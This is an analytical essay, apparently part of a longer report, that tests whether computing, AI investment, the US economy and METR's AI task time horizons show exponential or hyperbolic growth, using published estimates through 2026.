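Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, made the most careful comparison of these curves. Their six series measured data storage, bandwidth and calculations per second, each with and without an adjustment for cost. Five went back to the nineteenth century, and the technologies ranged from punch cards and mechanical calculators to optical disks and supercomputers. Each series included only record performances, so it never fell.

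Their main model was the growth equation with the feedback exponent estimated from the data. They also let the noise persist from one observation to the next, which an ordinary straight-line fit does not account for. The exponent was above 1 in all six series, by a statistically significant amount. They then compared this hyperbolic curve with three others using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra parameters.

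| Curve | Parameters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single exponential | 4 | Rejected in all six series |
| Hyperbola | 5 | Better than the single exponential in all six |
| Double exponential | 5 | Worse BIC than the hyperbola in four of six |
| Two exponentials with one break | 6 | Better BIC than the hyperbola in five of six |

The differences between the last three curves were too small to show which was best. The curves stayed close together over the period with data and then diverged widely. The singularity dates were so uncertain that Nagy and colleagues considered them useless for prediction.

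Their results provide strong evidence against a single exponential but very little evidence about feedback. In an appendix, they derive all three types of growth (slower than exponential, exponential and hyperbolic) from a simple model in which an innovation occurs only when the last of many requirements is met. The shape of the curve depends on the probability distribution of the waiting time. The model can therefore produce hyperbolic growth even though better technology never speeds up research.

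#### How separate technologies can look like one acceleration

A succession of technologies, each improving exponentially, can produce a nearly hyperbolic curve. Suppose one technology improves at a continuous rate of 10% a year for 40 years, its successor at 20% for 20 years, and a third at 40% for 10 years. Each improves performance about 55-fold. A hyperbola with an exponent of 1.17 passes exactly through the start, both changeovers and the end, and reaches infinity ten years after the third period ends.

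Between those points, performance is never more than 41% above the hyperbola, while over the whole 70 years it rises 163,000-fold. The gap would be hard to see on a log chart, and scattered data would hide it. But the two readings predict different growth after year 70. Growth keeps accelerating on the hyperbola, whereas if the technologies are separate, it stays at 40% until the third one reaches its limits or a better one replaces it.

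The economist William Nordhaus found a major break in computing speeds around the Second World War, when electronic machines replaced mechanical ones. Nagy and colleagues were cautious about such breaks, because once a model allows one, there is no reason to rule out others. They estimated the break from the data but did not interpret it as a technological revolution.

### What happened after the long series ended

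The data behind those six series date from 2006 or earlier, so later years provide a test. If Kurzweil's doubling times had continued along the hyperbola, computing power would have been doubling every six months by 2025. On the double exponential, the doubling time would have been nine months.

Epoch AI estimates that the performance bought by the average dollar spent on AI chips has grown about 49% a year since 2023, after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, it doubles about every 1.7 years. Nvidia's high profit margins lower the average performance per dollar. The best chip in the data, one of Google's, offered more than twice the average at the end of 2025, but the comparison favors Google's chips because Epoch AI counts them at what Google pays to obtain them. A one-off difference in price also does not change the growth rate.

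Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 was in 2016. This longer comparison also gives growth of roughly 49% a year, so performance per dollar in Nvidia's leading chips looks exponential over the decade, with no sign that the growth rate is rising.

The growth rate of computing power varies with the type of work. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers chips from the mid-2000s to 2025. Performance doubled every 1.43 years in 16-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI, and every 1.67 years in 32-bit arithmetic. In the 64-bit format that much scientific work needs, doubling took between 2.05 and 3.79 years. Prices doubled every five years, so 16-bit performance per dollar doubled about every two years. Memory size and bandwidth doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4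 years, which limits how much of the extra speed a chip can use.

Several other hardware trends have slowed:

- Memory chips quadrupled in capacity every three years for two decades. From 1998 they took two years to double, and between 2006 and 2010 they doubled only once, according to the textbook that Rieber quotes.
- The density of logic circuits grew by about 50% a year from 1998 to 2010 and much more slowly afterwards, according to DonanımHaber's *Yarı iletkenlerde yeni yol haritası*.
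- The chipmaker TSMC expects its A16 process to raise transistor density by only about 10% over the process before it, as VnEconomy's *TSMC sẵn sàng sản xuất chip A16 từ cuối năm nay* (2026) reports.
- The world's 500 fastest supercomputers improved more slowly from the second half of 2013. *Green HPC* (2024) puts their average doubling time at 1.87 years over the whole record.

AI chips kept improving because designers specialised them for AI and used less precise arithmetic. In computing, new sources of gains have often replaced fading ones. This has kept the overall growth rate up, but since 2000 performance per dollar has not accelerated as Kurzweil's figures would require.

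### The rising cost of each doubling

Keeping the doubling time of chip density steady has required rapidly growing research effort. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom and colleagues (2020) estimated the number of researchers at chip companies by dividing the companies' research spending by the wages of skilled workers. By 2014, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity, the growth rate per researcher, had fallen by about 6.8% a year.

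In Jones's research equation, these figures imply that φ, the effect of existing knowledge on new discoveries, is about 0.8 for chips. That is far higher than the −2.1 implied by the same work for the US economy as a whole, but still below 1. With a fixed number of researchers, growth in chip density would have halved in about 15 years and fallen from a continuous rate of 35% a year to about 9% by 2014. Kendiukhov took the growth rate for the first stage of his model from this industry, but the model leaves out the growing number of engineers who sustained that rate.

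Chipmaking equipment has also become more expensive. Moore shows that the price of the machines that print circuits rose exponentially, and he wrote in 2006 that the industry's capital costs were rising faster than its revenue. Nagy and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of a chip factory doubled every three years.

### Training compute

The computing power used to train AI has grown much faster than the performance of chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Pilz and colleagues, reports growth of 4.1-fold a year since 2010 for the most notable AI models. For frontier language models, Epoch AI estimates about fivefold growth a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. Both estimates fit an exponential, and the higher recent rate is not evidence of acceleration, because its interval includes rates below 4.1 and the two estimates cover different groups of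 models.

Faster chips account for only about a quarter of this growth, measured on a log scale. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* gives Epoch AI's breakdown for frontier models since 2018. Each year, developers used 1.7 times as many chips, ran them for 1.5 times as long, and used chips that were 1.4 times as fast. Together, these changes increased training compute 3.6-fold a year. Faster chips alone would have doubled it about every two years.

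Longer training runs are also a temporary source of growth. If the length of runs kept growing 1.5-fold a year, it would go from three months to more than five years in eight years, and the chips would be obsolete before a run finished.

### Total AI computing power

Estimates of the world's AI computing power depend heavily on the starting date and on what is counted.

| Measure | Period | Growth per year |
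|---|---|---|
| Total power of Nvidia's chips | Since 2019 | 2.3-fold |
| Global AI computing capacity | Since 2022 | 3.3-fold |
| AI chips sold each quarter | 2023 | about 6-fold |
| AI chips sold each quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5-fold |
| All AI chips sold to date | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 2.6-fold |

The first row comes from Epoch AI and the second from Stanford University's AI Index, as Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* reports it. In October 2026, Epoch AI published the two estimates for quarterly sales, and its *Data Insights* gives the last figure. The rate since 2022 is probably high because companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 chips in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

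The slowdown in quarterly sales from sixfold to 2.5-fold growth implies an exponent of about 0.67. The series is too short to be good evidence about long-run feedback, and starting it in 2023 makes a slowdown almost inevitable. A longer comparison, between Nvidia's 2.3-fold growth since 2019 and the 2.5-fold growth in sales since 2024, gives an exponent of about 1.03, which looks exponential. However, the first figure is for chips in existence and the second is for new sales. Epoch AI found some signs that growth had slowed further since 2024, but they were not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between generations of chips.

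A different measure of the same chips gives much faster growth. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, because newer chips have more memory and faster connections as well as more raw speed. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) explains that this pace is unlikely to last because chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added only 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier. When sales grow more slowly than the total stock, the stock's growth has to slow too. Moving from Nvidia's H200 to its GB300 raised capacity per chip eightfold, but Epoch AI expects only a 2.2-fold gain from the next step. Epoch AI's figures are also theoretical, and in a test with one AI model, the GB300 achieved about half its estimated capacity.

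### Better chips and more spending

Growth in total computing power depends on a technology trend and a spending trend, which have moved in opposite directions since 2023. The table combines Epoch AI's estimates of performance per dollar with the sum of its quarterly spending figures, in constant 2025 dollars.

| | 2023 to 2024 | 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI chips | 3.1-fold | 1.6-fold |
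| Performance per dollar | 1.2-fold | 1.9-fold |
| Computing power sold | 3.8-fold | 3.1-fold |

The surge of 2023 came almost entirely from higher spending. Between the first and last quarters of that year, spending rose from $3.8 billion to $15.5 billion, while performance per dollar hardly changed. From early 2023 to the end of 2025, spending rose 16-fold and performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold. Better chips therefore account for about a quarter of the growth on a log scale, roughly the same share as in training compute.

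The faster improvement in chips in 2025 is not good evidence of feedback either. Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Comparing the two periods gives an implied exponent of about 6, but this is not a reliable estimate because it reflects one technology replacing another, over a period too short to include more than one replacement.

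The effects of technology and spending are harder to separate if production improves technology. Under Wright's law, costs fall as a power of cumulative production. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues found in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013) that this rule and Moore's law predicted costs almost equally well, because production usually grows exponentially too. If Wright's law is correct, spending leads to better chips as well as more of them, and a slowdown in spending would eventually slow technological progress.

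Spending could also become part of a hyperbolic loop if better AI earned more revenue and developers spent that revenue on chips. Spending growth should then rise as AI improves. The growth rate fell from 2023 to 2025, although shortages of chips or electricity could have held it back. Spending is also becoming large relative to the economy. Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year and thinks that a sharp acceleration in the production of computing power would require dramatic economic changes. At 1.6-fold growth a year, this spending would exceed the world's present output in about ten years. Its growth will have to slow long before then unless AI makes the economy itself grow much faster.

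## Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity, and the economy in 2026

Cheaper computing speeds up a whole economy only if computers can replace the other inputs to production, such as human work, energy and materials. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, built a growth model around this condition and asked what US statistics should show if explosive growth were on its way. Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, counts growth above 20% a year as a singularity, and he concluded that one was not near. In the introduction to the 2021 journal version, which the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024) reproduces, he calls this conclusion tentative and offers his tests of the statistics as an early warning.

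### When cheap computing speeds up growth

The model has two inputs, information capital (such as computers and software) and labour, which stands for every slow-growing input. Its key number is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly firms shift towards an input when it becomes relatively cheaper. If capital becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour and firms use 1.25% more capital per worker, the elasticity is 1.25. Capital's share of spending then rises, because its quantity rises by more than its price falls. If firms use only 0.5% more capital per worker, the elasticity is 0.5 and capital's share falls.

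The standard formula with a constant elasticity is:

Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is output, L is labour, a is a constant, and K is effective capital (the amount of equipment multiplied by its productivity). The elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ). In the table, labour is fixed, output starts at 1, and the capital share starts at one third.

| Elasticity | Output with 100 times the capital | Capital's share | Output with 10,000 times the capital | Capital's share |
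|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.49 | 0.5% | 1.50 | 0.005% |
| 1 | 4.6 | 33% | 21.5 | 33% |
| 2 | 16 | 83% | 1,156 | 98% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, output can never pass 1.5, because labour limits it. With an elasticity of 1, each hundredfold increase in capital multiplies output by 4.6. With an elasticity of 2, the first hundredfold increase multiplies output by 16 and the second by 72.

Reinvestment accelerates growth further. The economy invests a fixed share of its output, s, in making information capital. Once labour hardly matters, output is proportional to effective capital, and the capital stock grows at the rate s·c·e^(ht), where c is a constant and h is the yearly improvement in information technology. Output therefore grows double exponentially, so it does not reach a finite-time singularity as it does in Kendiukhov's model.

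Hanson points out in *Failed Singularity Model* that growth accelerates in Nordhaus's model even though the rate of innovation never changes. The model therefore has no AI that speeds up AI research. Growth accelerates instead because machines replace workers across the economy, and Nordhaus designed his tests to detect this second route to faster growth.

In Nordhaus's main example, labour is constant, technology improves by 10% a year and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. It takes this long because the elasticity is only slightly above 1. Raising capital's share from a third to 80% requires a 33,000-fold increase in effective capital with an elasticity of 1.25, but only a 64-fold increase with an elasticity of 2. Wages also rise, by 200% a year in year 80, although labour's share of income shrinks towards zero.

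Consumers can also substitute toward goods whose prices are falling fast. If those goods take up a growing share of spending, they raise average growth, though never above the growth rate of the fastest sector. Nordhaus looked for this shift in US data on 89 kinds of consumer spending since 1929. Overall, the sectors with the fastest price declines lost a small share of spending, which slowed consumption growth by roughly 0.1 percentage points a year.

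### What Nordhaus found

The first six rows below are his formal tests of the production side. He also examined wages and the prices of capital goods.

| Measure | Sign of an approaching singularity | Finding | Result | Projected date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution | Above 1 | Close to 1 | Ambiguous | None |
| Productivity growth | Rising | 1.0% a year in 2000–2014, well below its 1950s peak | Failed | None |
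| Capital's share of income | Rising | Up nearly 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Passed slowly | About 2100 |
| Capital-output ratio | Rising ever faster | Down 0.2% a year in 2000–2012 | Failed | None |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rising | 4.6% in 1960, 10.1% in 2012 | Passed slowly | Over 100 years away |
| Productivity outside information technology | Rising, if statistics miss gains in computing | No general speed-up | Failed | None |
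| Wage growth | Rising | 1.5% a year in 2000–2013, down from 2.6% in the 1990s | Failed | None |
| Prices of capital goods | Falling fast | Falling slowly outside computing | Failed | None |

The elasticity matters most and is the hardest to estimate. Estimates in the earlier studies Nordhaus reviews range from about 0.7 to 1.25. His own estimate for 1948–2014 is 1.08 if substitution explains the whole change in capital's share, and 0.66 if he also allows for technology steadily favouring one input. For information-processing equipment alone, he estimates 1.57 for 1929–2015 but only 0.71 since 2000.

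Both projected dates come from extending slow trends. In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share passes about 80%, so Nordhaus asked when each share would reach that level. The share of information capital (computing equipment plus intellectual property) would reach 80% around 2150 if it kept growing at the same percentage rate as in 1960–2012, but would take more than 600 years if it kept gaining the same number of percentage points a year.

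Extrapolating in a straight line can also give too late a date for capital's share of income to reach a given level, because in Nordhaus's model the share rises faster as capital accumulates faster. In a rough simulation using his elasticity and rate of technical progress, with an initial capital share of a third and initial capital growth of 5% a year, the share reaches 80% after about 55 years. At its starting pace, it would take 70 years.

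The test for hidden gains examines productivity in industries that buy computers. If official figures missed most of the improvement in computers bought by airlines, for example, the airlines' output would rise with no recorded rise in inputs, and their measured productivity would jump. Nordhaus found no such pattern across industries between 1987 and 2014. Businesses bought 77% of information technology in 2002, so most missed gains should have appeared in their output.

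Measured productivity could still omit gains that go straight to consumers. Consumers' purchases of information technology came to about 2.5% of GDP. Nordhaus calculates that missing 10% a year of improvement in them would lower measured productivity growth by 0.025 percentage points, but the correct figure is 0.25 points. A shortfall of that size is substantial when productivity is growing by 1% a year, but correcting it would not reveal explosive growth.

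### The tests in 2026

US productivity growth has recovered, but only to about its 1947–2007 average. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* covers the year to the third quarter of 2026. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) uses the same agency's data and reports growth of 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% in 2007–2019. (The 3.6% in its title is a single quarter's growth at an annual rate, a very noisy measure.) ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025) puts growth in output per hour at 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007.

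The implied exponent therefore depends on the comparison period. Comparing the years since 2019 with 2007–2019 gives about 3.3, while comparing them with 1947–2007 gives about 0.95. The recent improvement of 0.7 percentage points is also uncertain, with a standard error of about 0.5 points if yearly growth carries one percentage point of random noise.

The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson is more optimistic. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports Brynjolfsson's argument that productivity grew about twice as fast in 2025 as it had on average over the previous decade, as companies began to see returns on earlier investment. He may be right that AI is contributing, but one good year is poor evidence that growth will keep accelerating.

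Capital's share of income has continued to rise at about the pace Nordhaus measured. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) reports that labour received 63.9% of nonfarm business output in early 2000 and 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026. Capital's share, counted here as everything that does not go to labour, has therefore risen by about 0.41 points a year, to 47%. It would reach 80% around 2107 at that pace, or around 2097 at Nordhaus's 0.47 points a year, so a decade of new data has barely changed his projected date.

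Labour's share of 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026 is a record low, down from a peak of 66.2% in late 1960 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). The Bureau of Labor Statistics first reported 52.8% for the second quarter, in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, but it has presumably revised that figure upwards, because it describes the third-quarter figure as the lowest since 1947. A broader measure, the share of pay and benefits in the income of the whole economy, also fell, from about 58% in 1970 to 49.6% in the third quarter, according to Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026).

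Investors receive only part of the income share that labour has lost. The economist Ray Perryman explains in Texas Border Business' *Nonfarm Business Sector Records Lowest Labor Share in Economic History* that nearly 17 cents of each dollar of gross income covers depreciation and about 10 cents goes to taxes. After these adjustments, the share of profits, interest and rents has risen from about 17% in 2000 to 22.6%, an increase roughly half as large as that in the gross figure. Computers and software wear out quickly, so buying more of them raises depreciation even if their owners get no richer.

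The timing is also a problem for the singularity reading. In Nordhaus's model, the capital share rises as growth accelerates. In the United States, much of the fall in labour's share of income happened before modern AI, and in 2007–2019 it coincided with unusually slow productivity growth. Something other than the model's mechanism must explain a good part of the fall.

Recent data on information capital look more like an approaching singularity, at least for new investment. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, puts US spending on data centres, computers and communications equipment at about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year. All other private investment has fallen from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–2024 to 16.1%. So these categories make up about 13% of private investment, before counting software. Information-processing equipment was only 3.7% of the capital stock in 2012. Its share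 of the stock will rise more slowly than its share of investment, because the equipment needs replacing so often. The fall in other investment also makes it less likely that growth in the overall capital-output ratio is accelerating.

The evidence on prices is mixed. The New York Fed (2026) finds that demand from AI companies has pushed up prices over the past two years and that the increases are now reaching consumer electronics. But the model depends on the price of computing power, not the price of a chip, and AI chips have kept improving in performance per dollar, so computing can get cheaper even when each chip costs more.

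Pay has not accelerated. Real hourly compensation rose 1.0% over the year to the third quarter, as The Tribune reports, about half as fast as productivity. This counts against Nordhaus's model, but Trammell and Korinek show that wages can stagnate while output takes off if machines become perfect substitutes for workers.

In the 2025 revision of their survey, they also conclude that the elasticity between capital and labour is still no higher than 1. But an estimate from past data is weak evidence about machines that do not yet exist. In their view, the central question is whether AI will raise the elasticity.

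### Building data centres and using them

A data centre raises demand while companies are building it, whether or not it ever makes anyone more productive. Only an increase in what the economy can produce could sustain faster growth for long.

Furman estimates the demand effect with the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy. By the third quarter of 2026, investment in data centres and their equipment exceeded its 2015–2022 trend by 1.3% of GDP. He removes this excess to see how the economy would have developed without it, and estimates that the boom by itself has raised GDP by only about 0.3% and lowered unemployment by about 0.1 percentage points. The effect is small partly because companies import most of the equipment, so about one percentage point of the 1.3% went abroad, and US output does not include imports. The economy was also already close to full employment, so the extra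 demand pushes up interest rates and holds back other investment, such as housing.

Higher share prices matter as much as the buildings. When Furman adds the stock market boom, which makes households richer and more willing to spend, the combined effect rises to 0.6% of GDP and 0.3 points of unemployment. The GDP figures are increases in the level of output over about two years, not additions to annual growth. In Furman's model, ending both booms would lower growth by about half a point in the next year and a quarter of a point in the year after.

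The research firm Capital Economics has a somewhat higher estimate. It calculates that AI investment added 0.3 percentage points to growth in 2025 and expects about the same for 2026, according to CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth* (2026). On either estimate, demand from the AI boom explains only a small part of US growth.

Furman's calculation leaves out productivity gains. He believes they have begun, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". The shape of future growth depends on these gains, which are much harder to estimate than the effect of construction.

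#### Is AI investment itself accelerating?

The investment series looks more hyperbolic than anything else in the 2026 economy. Capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle rose from $97 billion in 2020 to $416 billion in 2025, or 34% a year, and is forecast to reach $801 billion in 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026). That would be 93% growth in one year, with an implied exponent of about 1.8.

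Much of the acceleration in capital spending comes from using up spare cash and then borrowing. Capital spending equaled 38% of the five companies' operating cash flow in 2020 and 69% in 2025, and is on course to reach 113% in 2026. A company can make that shift only once, so a lasting feedback loop would require AI revenue to grow as fast as the spending. Capital Economics already expects spending growth to slow, with spending of about $1 trillion in 2027.

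Even with slower growth, the boom would be large by historical standards. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) describes economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh's projection of $10.3 trillion of investment from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.6% of US GDP a year. Investment in railways was 2.2% of GDP between 1870 and 1890, and investment in highways was 1.1% between 1956 and 1973.

Companies investing on this scale expect large returns. Their expectations may be wrong, but they are some evidence about the future, which output figures cannot provide. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech’s Spending?* (2026) presents finance professor Jessica Wachter's argument that productivity may have to nearly triple to justify the spending. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics told CBS News that the major AI companies would need $2 trillion in revenue by the early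 2030s, which he thinks very unlikely.

### Would output show an acceleration late?

AI could change a great deal before its effects appear in output figures. Some benefits never enter those figures because people pay little or nothing for them. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, cites studies that found large gains to households from online shopping and good internet access. Free or cheap AI could have similar effects. But this explains missing consumer benefits better than missing business gains, since more productive businesses should produce more output to sell.

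Slow adoption is a better explanation. Steam-age factories drove their machines with belts from one large central engine. Electric motors allowed a different layout, but manufacturers had to redesign their plants to use it. In testimony to the US Senate, Rinehart (2026) dates the main experiments with new production methods to the years after 1914–17, decades after the first power stations.

Companies that adopt AI also spend money on training and reorganisation, much of which national accounts do not record as investment. Measured productivity is therefore too low at first and too high later, when the spending pays off. Economists call this the productivity J-curve. It can explain why gains are late, but it also weakens Brynjolfsson's evidence, because returns on earlier investment raise measured growth only temporarily.

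Bottlenecks can delay the gains even after adoption. If AI does half of every job at no cost and people must do the rest, output per worker can at most double. If AI does 90%, output per worker can rise tenfold, and at 99% a hundredfold, so most of the gain comes from the last few per cent. Nordhaus makes the same point with aircraft, where going from two pilots to one doubles labour productivity and going from one to none raises it without limit.

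The same arithmetic limits how much work AI can already have automated. Since 2019, productivity has grown about 0.7 percentage points a year faster than in the previous business cycle, which adds up to about 5%. Even if AI caused all of this extra growth, that would correspond to automating about 5% of work, assuming that the freed workers moved to equally productive jobs. AI systems may be able to do far more work than the economy was yet using them for.

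Natural resources could remain a bottleneck after full automation. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which machines can do all the work but land and other fixed resources still earn 5% of income. In the long run, such an economy grows at 1/0.05, or 20, times the rate of technological progress. Before automation, when capital earns a third of income, the multiple is 1.5. If technology improves by 1% a year, automation raises growth from 1.5% to 20% a year. Growth would be much faster but still exponential, so a hyperbola fitted to the transition would give a misleading forecast.

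Another of their models would give almost no warning before growth accelerates. Suppose companies know how to build a machine that can do any job, but hiring people is cheaper. Wages rise with ordinary progress until the machine becomes cheaper. Before then, growth and capital's share are constant, so most of Nordhaus's tests fail. Afterwards, capital and labour are perfect substitutes for any further work, and growth accelerates. The only useful warning sign is the cost of the machine relative to wages. In a real economy, different jobs would switch at different times, so the first switches should provide some warning.

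Nordhaus asks whether the economy is accelerating, and output is the right place to look for that. Growth in computing matters to the economy only in proportion to the value of what it produces. An effect that has not reached output may still arrive, but it is not yet an economic acceleration. Critics of the tests conclude that past economic data cannot reveal a threshold that AI has not yet crossed. This is a fair objection to using the tests to date a breakthrough in AI, as Kendiukhov's model illustrates, since its growth stays steady until parity.

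A long delay between AI capability and economic output could still hide most of a hyperbolic rise in capability. With a feedback exponent of 2, the annual growth rate is 1 divided by the number of years left before the singularity. If output follows capability exactly but ten years late, output grows by 5% a year when capability is growing by 10%, with ten years left, and by only 8% when capability is growing by 50%, with two years left. Anyone watching output alone would badly underestimate the speed of AI progress, though growth of 5% or 8% would stand out against the 2.1% productivity growth of 2026.

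## The length of tasks that AI can complete

Measuring AI systems directly avoids the delay between capability and economic output. The most widely cited measurements are the time horizons published by METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI systems work on their own. Time horizons measure task length, which has no maximum, so they can show exponential growth for longer than most benchmarks, which have a maximum score.

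### How METR measures a time horizon

METR gives people and AI systems the same tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 of them, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest is to identify which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person three seconds. One of the longer ones, rated at eight hours, is to write code that makes a financial testing tool run 30 times faster. The researchers timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks, and a task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. The researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks.

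Each AI system then attempts every task several times. Its success rate falls as tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve to the decline. Written in terms of odds, the curve is:

odds of success = (h/t)^β

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the system's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply the odds of success fall as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds are even. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the odds are 4 to 1.

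Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. These imply a β of about 1, so each doubling of task length halves the odds of success. Claude should therefore complete about two thirds of 30-minute tasks and a fifth of four-hour tasks. Its 99% horizon would be 36 seconds. METR doesn't report horizons at such high reliability, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks would distort the result.

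A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an AI system can keep working. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that when AI systems can complete a task, they usually do so several times faster than people. A system also doesn't have an even chance of success on every task at its horizon. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR has found similar exponential trends outside software, but with very different time horizons.

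### The 2025 result

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months (212 days, 95% confidence interval 171 to 249) between 2019 and early 2025. GPT-3, from 2020, failed every task longer than a minute, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was about an hour. The 80% horizon was roughly a fifth as long and doubled every 213 days.

METR also fitted a straight line and a hyperbola to the same data, and the exponential fitted much better than either. This result is stronger evidence for exponential growth than a good exponential fit to US income, because the series covers about ten doublings instead of four. It doesn't rule out every hyperbola, since one with an exponent only slightly above 1 would have looked much like an exponential over this range.

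Data from models released in 2024 suggested faster growth, with a doubling time of 104 days. Kwa and colleagues thought this was hard to distinguish from noise and warned that extrapolating from one year of models would not be robust.

### Faster growth and a test that ran out of hard tasks

In January 2026, METR released a second version of the test, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The table gives the doubling times on both versions, with 95% confidence intervals where METR reported them.

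| Models included | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(The first row of the last column uses the original estimates for models from before 2023, which METR did not retest.)

Both versions show faster growth in later models, but how much faster depends on the tasks. The new tasks lowered the estimated horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the two sets of tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty. People had completed only five of the 31 longest tasks under timed conditions, so the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

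By then the best models were solving most of the long tasks too, so METR had few tasks left that could measure their limits. According to Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That was twice the horizon of the previous leader two months earlier, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The interval spans 3.7 doublings, or about a year of progress at the recent pace. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the latest acceleration was real.

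Estimates of time horizons also became more sensitive to choices in the analysis. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in regularisation, the part of a statistical fit that discourages extreme values. Correcting it lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less, so the mistake had made growth look slightly too fast. In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

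METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026, from a test that adds much longer tasks. In the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the results show models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks models can finish keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

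The update also covers work that requires judgement, where AI did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. It also reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The exponential therefore describes tasks with checkable answers, and the same growth rate may not apply to choosing what to research.

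### Why doubling times might keep shrinking

*AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in 2025, gives a reason to expect the time horizon to grow faster than exponentially. Long tasks may require few skills beyond those needed for medium-length tasks. Someone who can plan, check and correct a month of work can probably manage two months, so going from one-month to two-month tasks should be easier for AI than going from one-minute to two-minute tasks was.

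In the simplest version, each doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the one before. If the first takes D days and each of the others takes 10% less, the total for infinitely many doublings is:

D (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ...) = 10D

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the curve is a hyperbola. The growth rate rises by a factor of 1/0.9 with each doubling of the level, which gives a feedback exponent of 1.15. If each doubling takes 15% less time, the exponent is 1.23 and the total time for infinitely many doublings is 6.7D, where D is the time the first doubling takes.

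The argument about skills is plausible, but the opposite could easily be true. A long project may depend more on skills that hardly matter in a short one, such as noticing early that an approach won't work. The results on judgement suggest that it does.

A falling error rate is another possible mechanism. Suppose a task consists of many steps, and the system has an independent probability e of making a fatal mistake at each one. The chance of completing N steps is (1 − e)^N, so the 50% horizon is about 0.69/e steps. An error rate of 1% gives 69 steps and an error rate of 0.1% gives 693. If the error rate halves at regular intervals, the horizon grows exponentially. If the error rate falls by the same amount every year, the horizon grows hyperbolically, at a rate proportional to its square, and becomes infinite when the error rate reaches zero.

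A mistake counts as fatal here only if the system fails to correct it, and AI systems have become better at recovering. Kwa and colleagues classified failed attempts and found that a late-2023 version of GPT-4 got stuck repeating an unsuccessful action in 12 of 31 cases, compared with 2 of 32 for OpenAI's later o1 model. But there is no particular reason to expect the rate of fatal mistakes to fall in a straight line to exactly zero.

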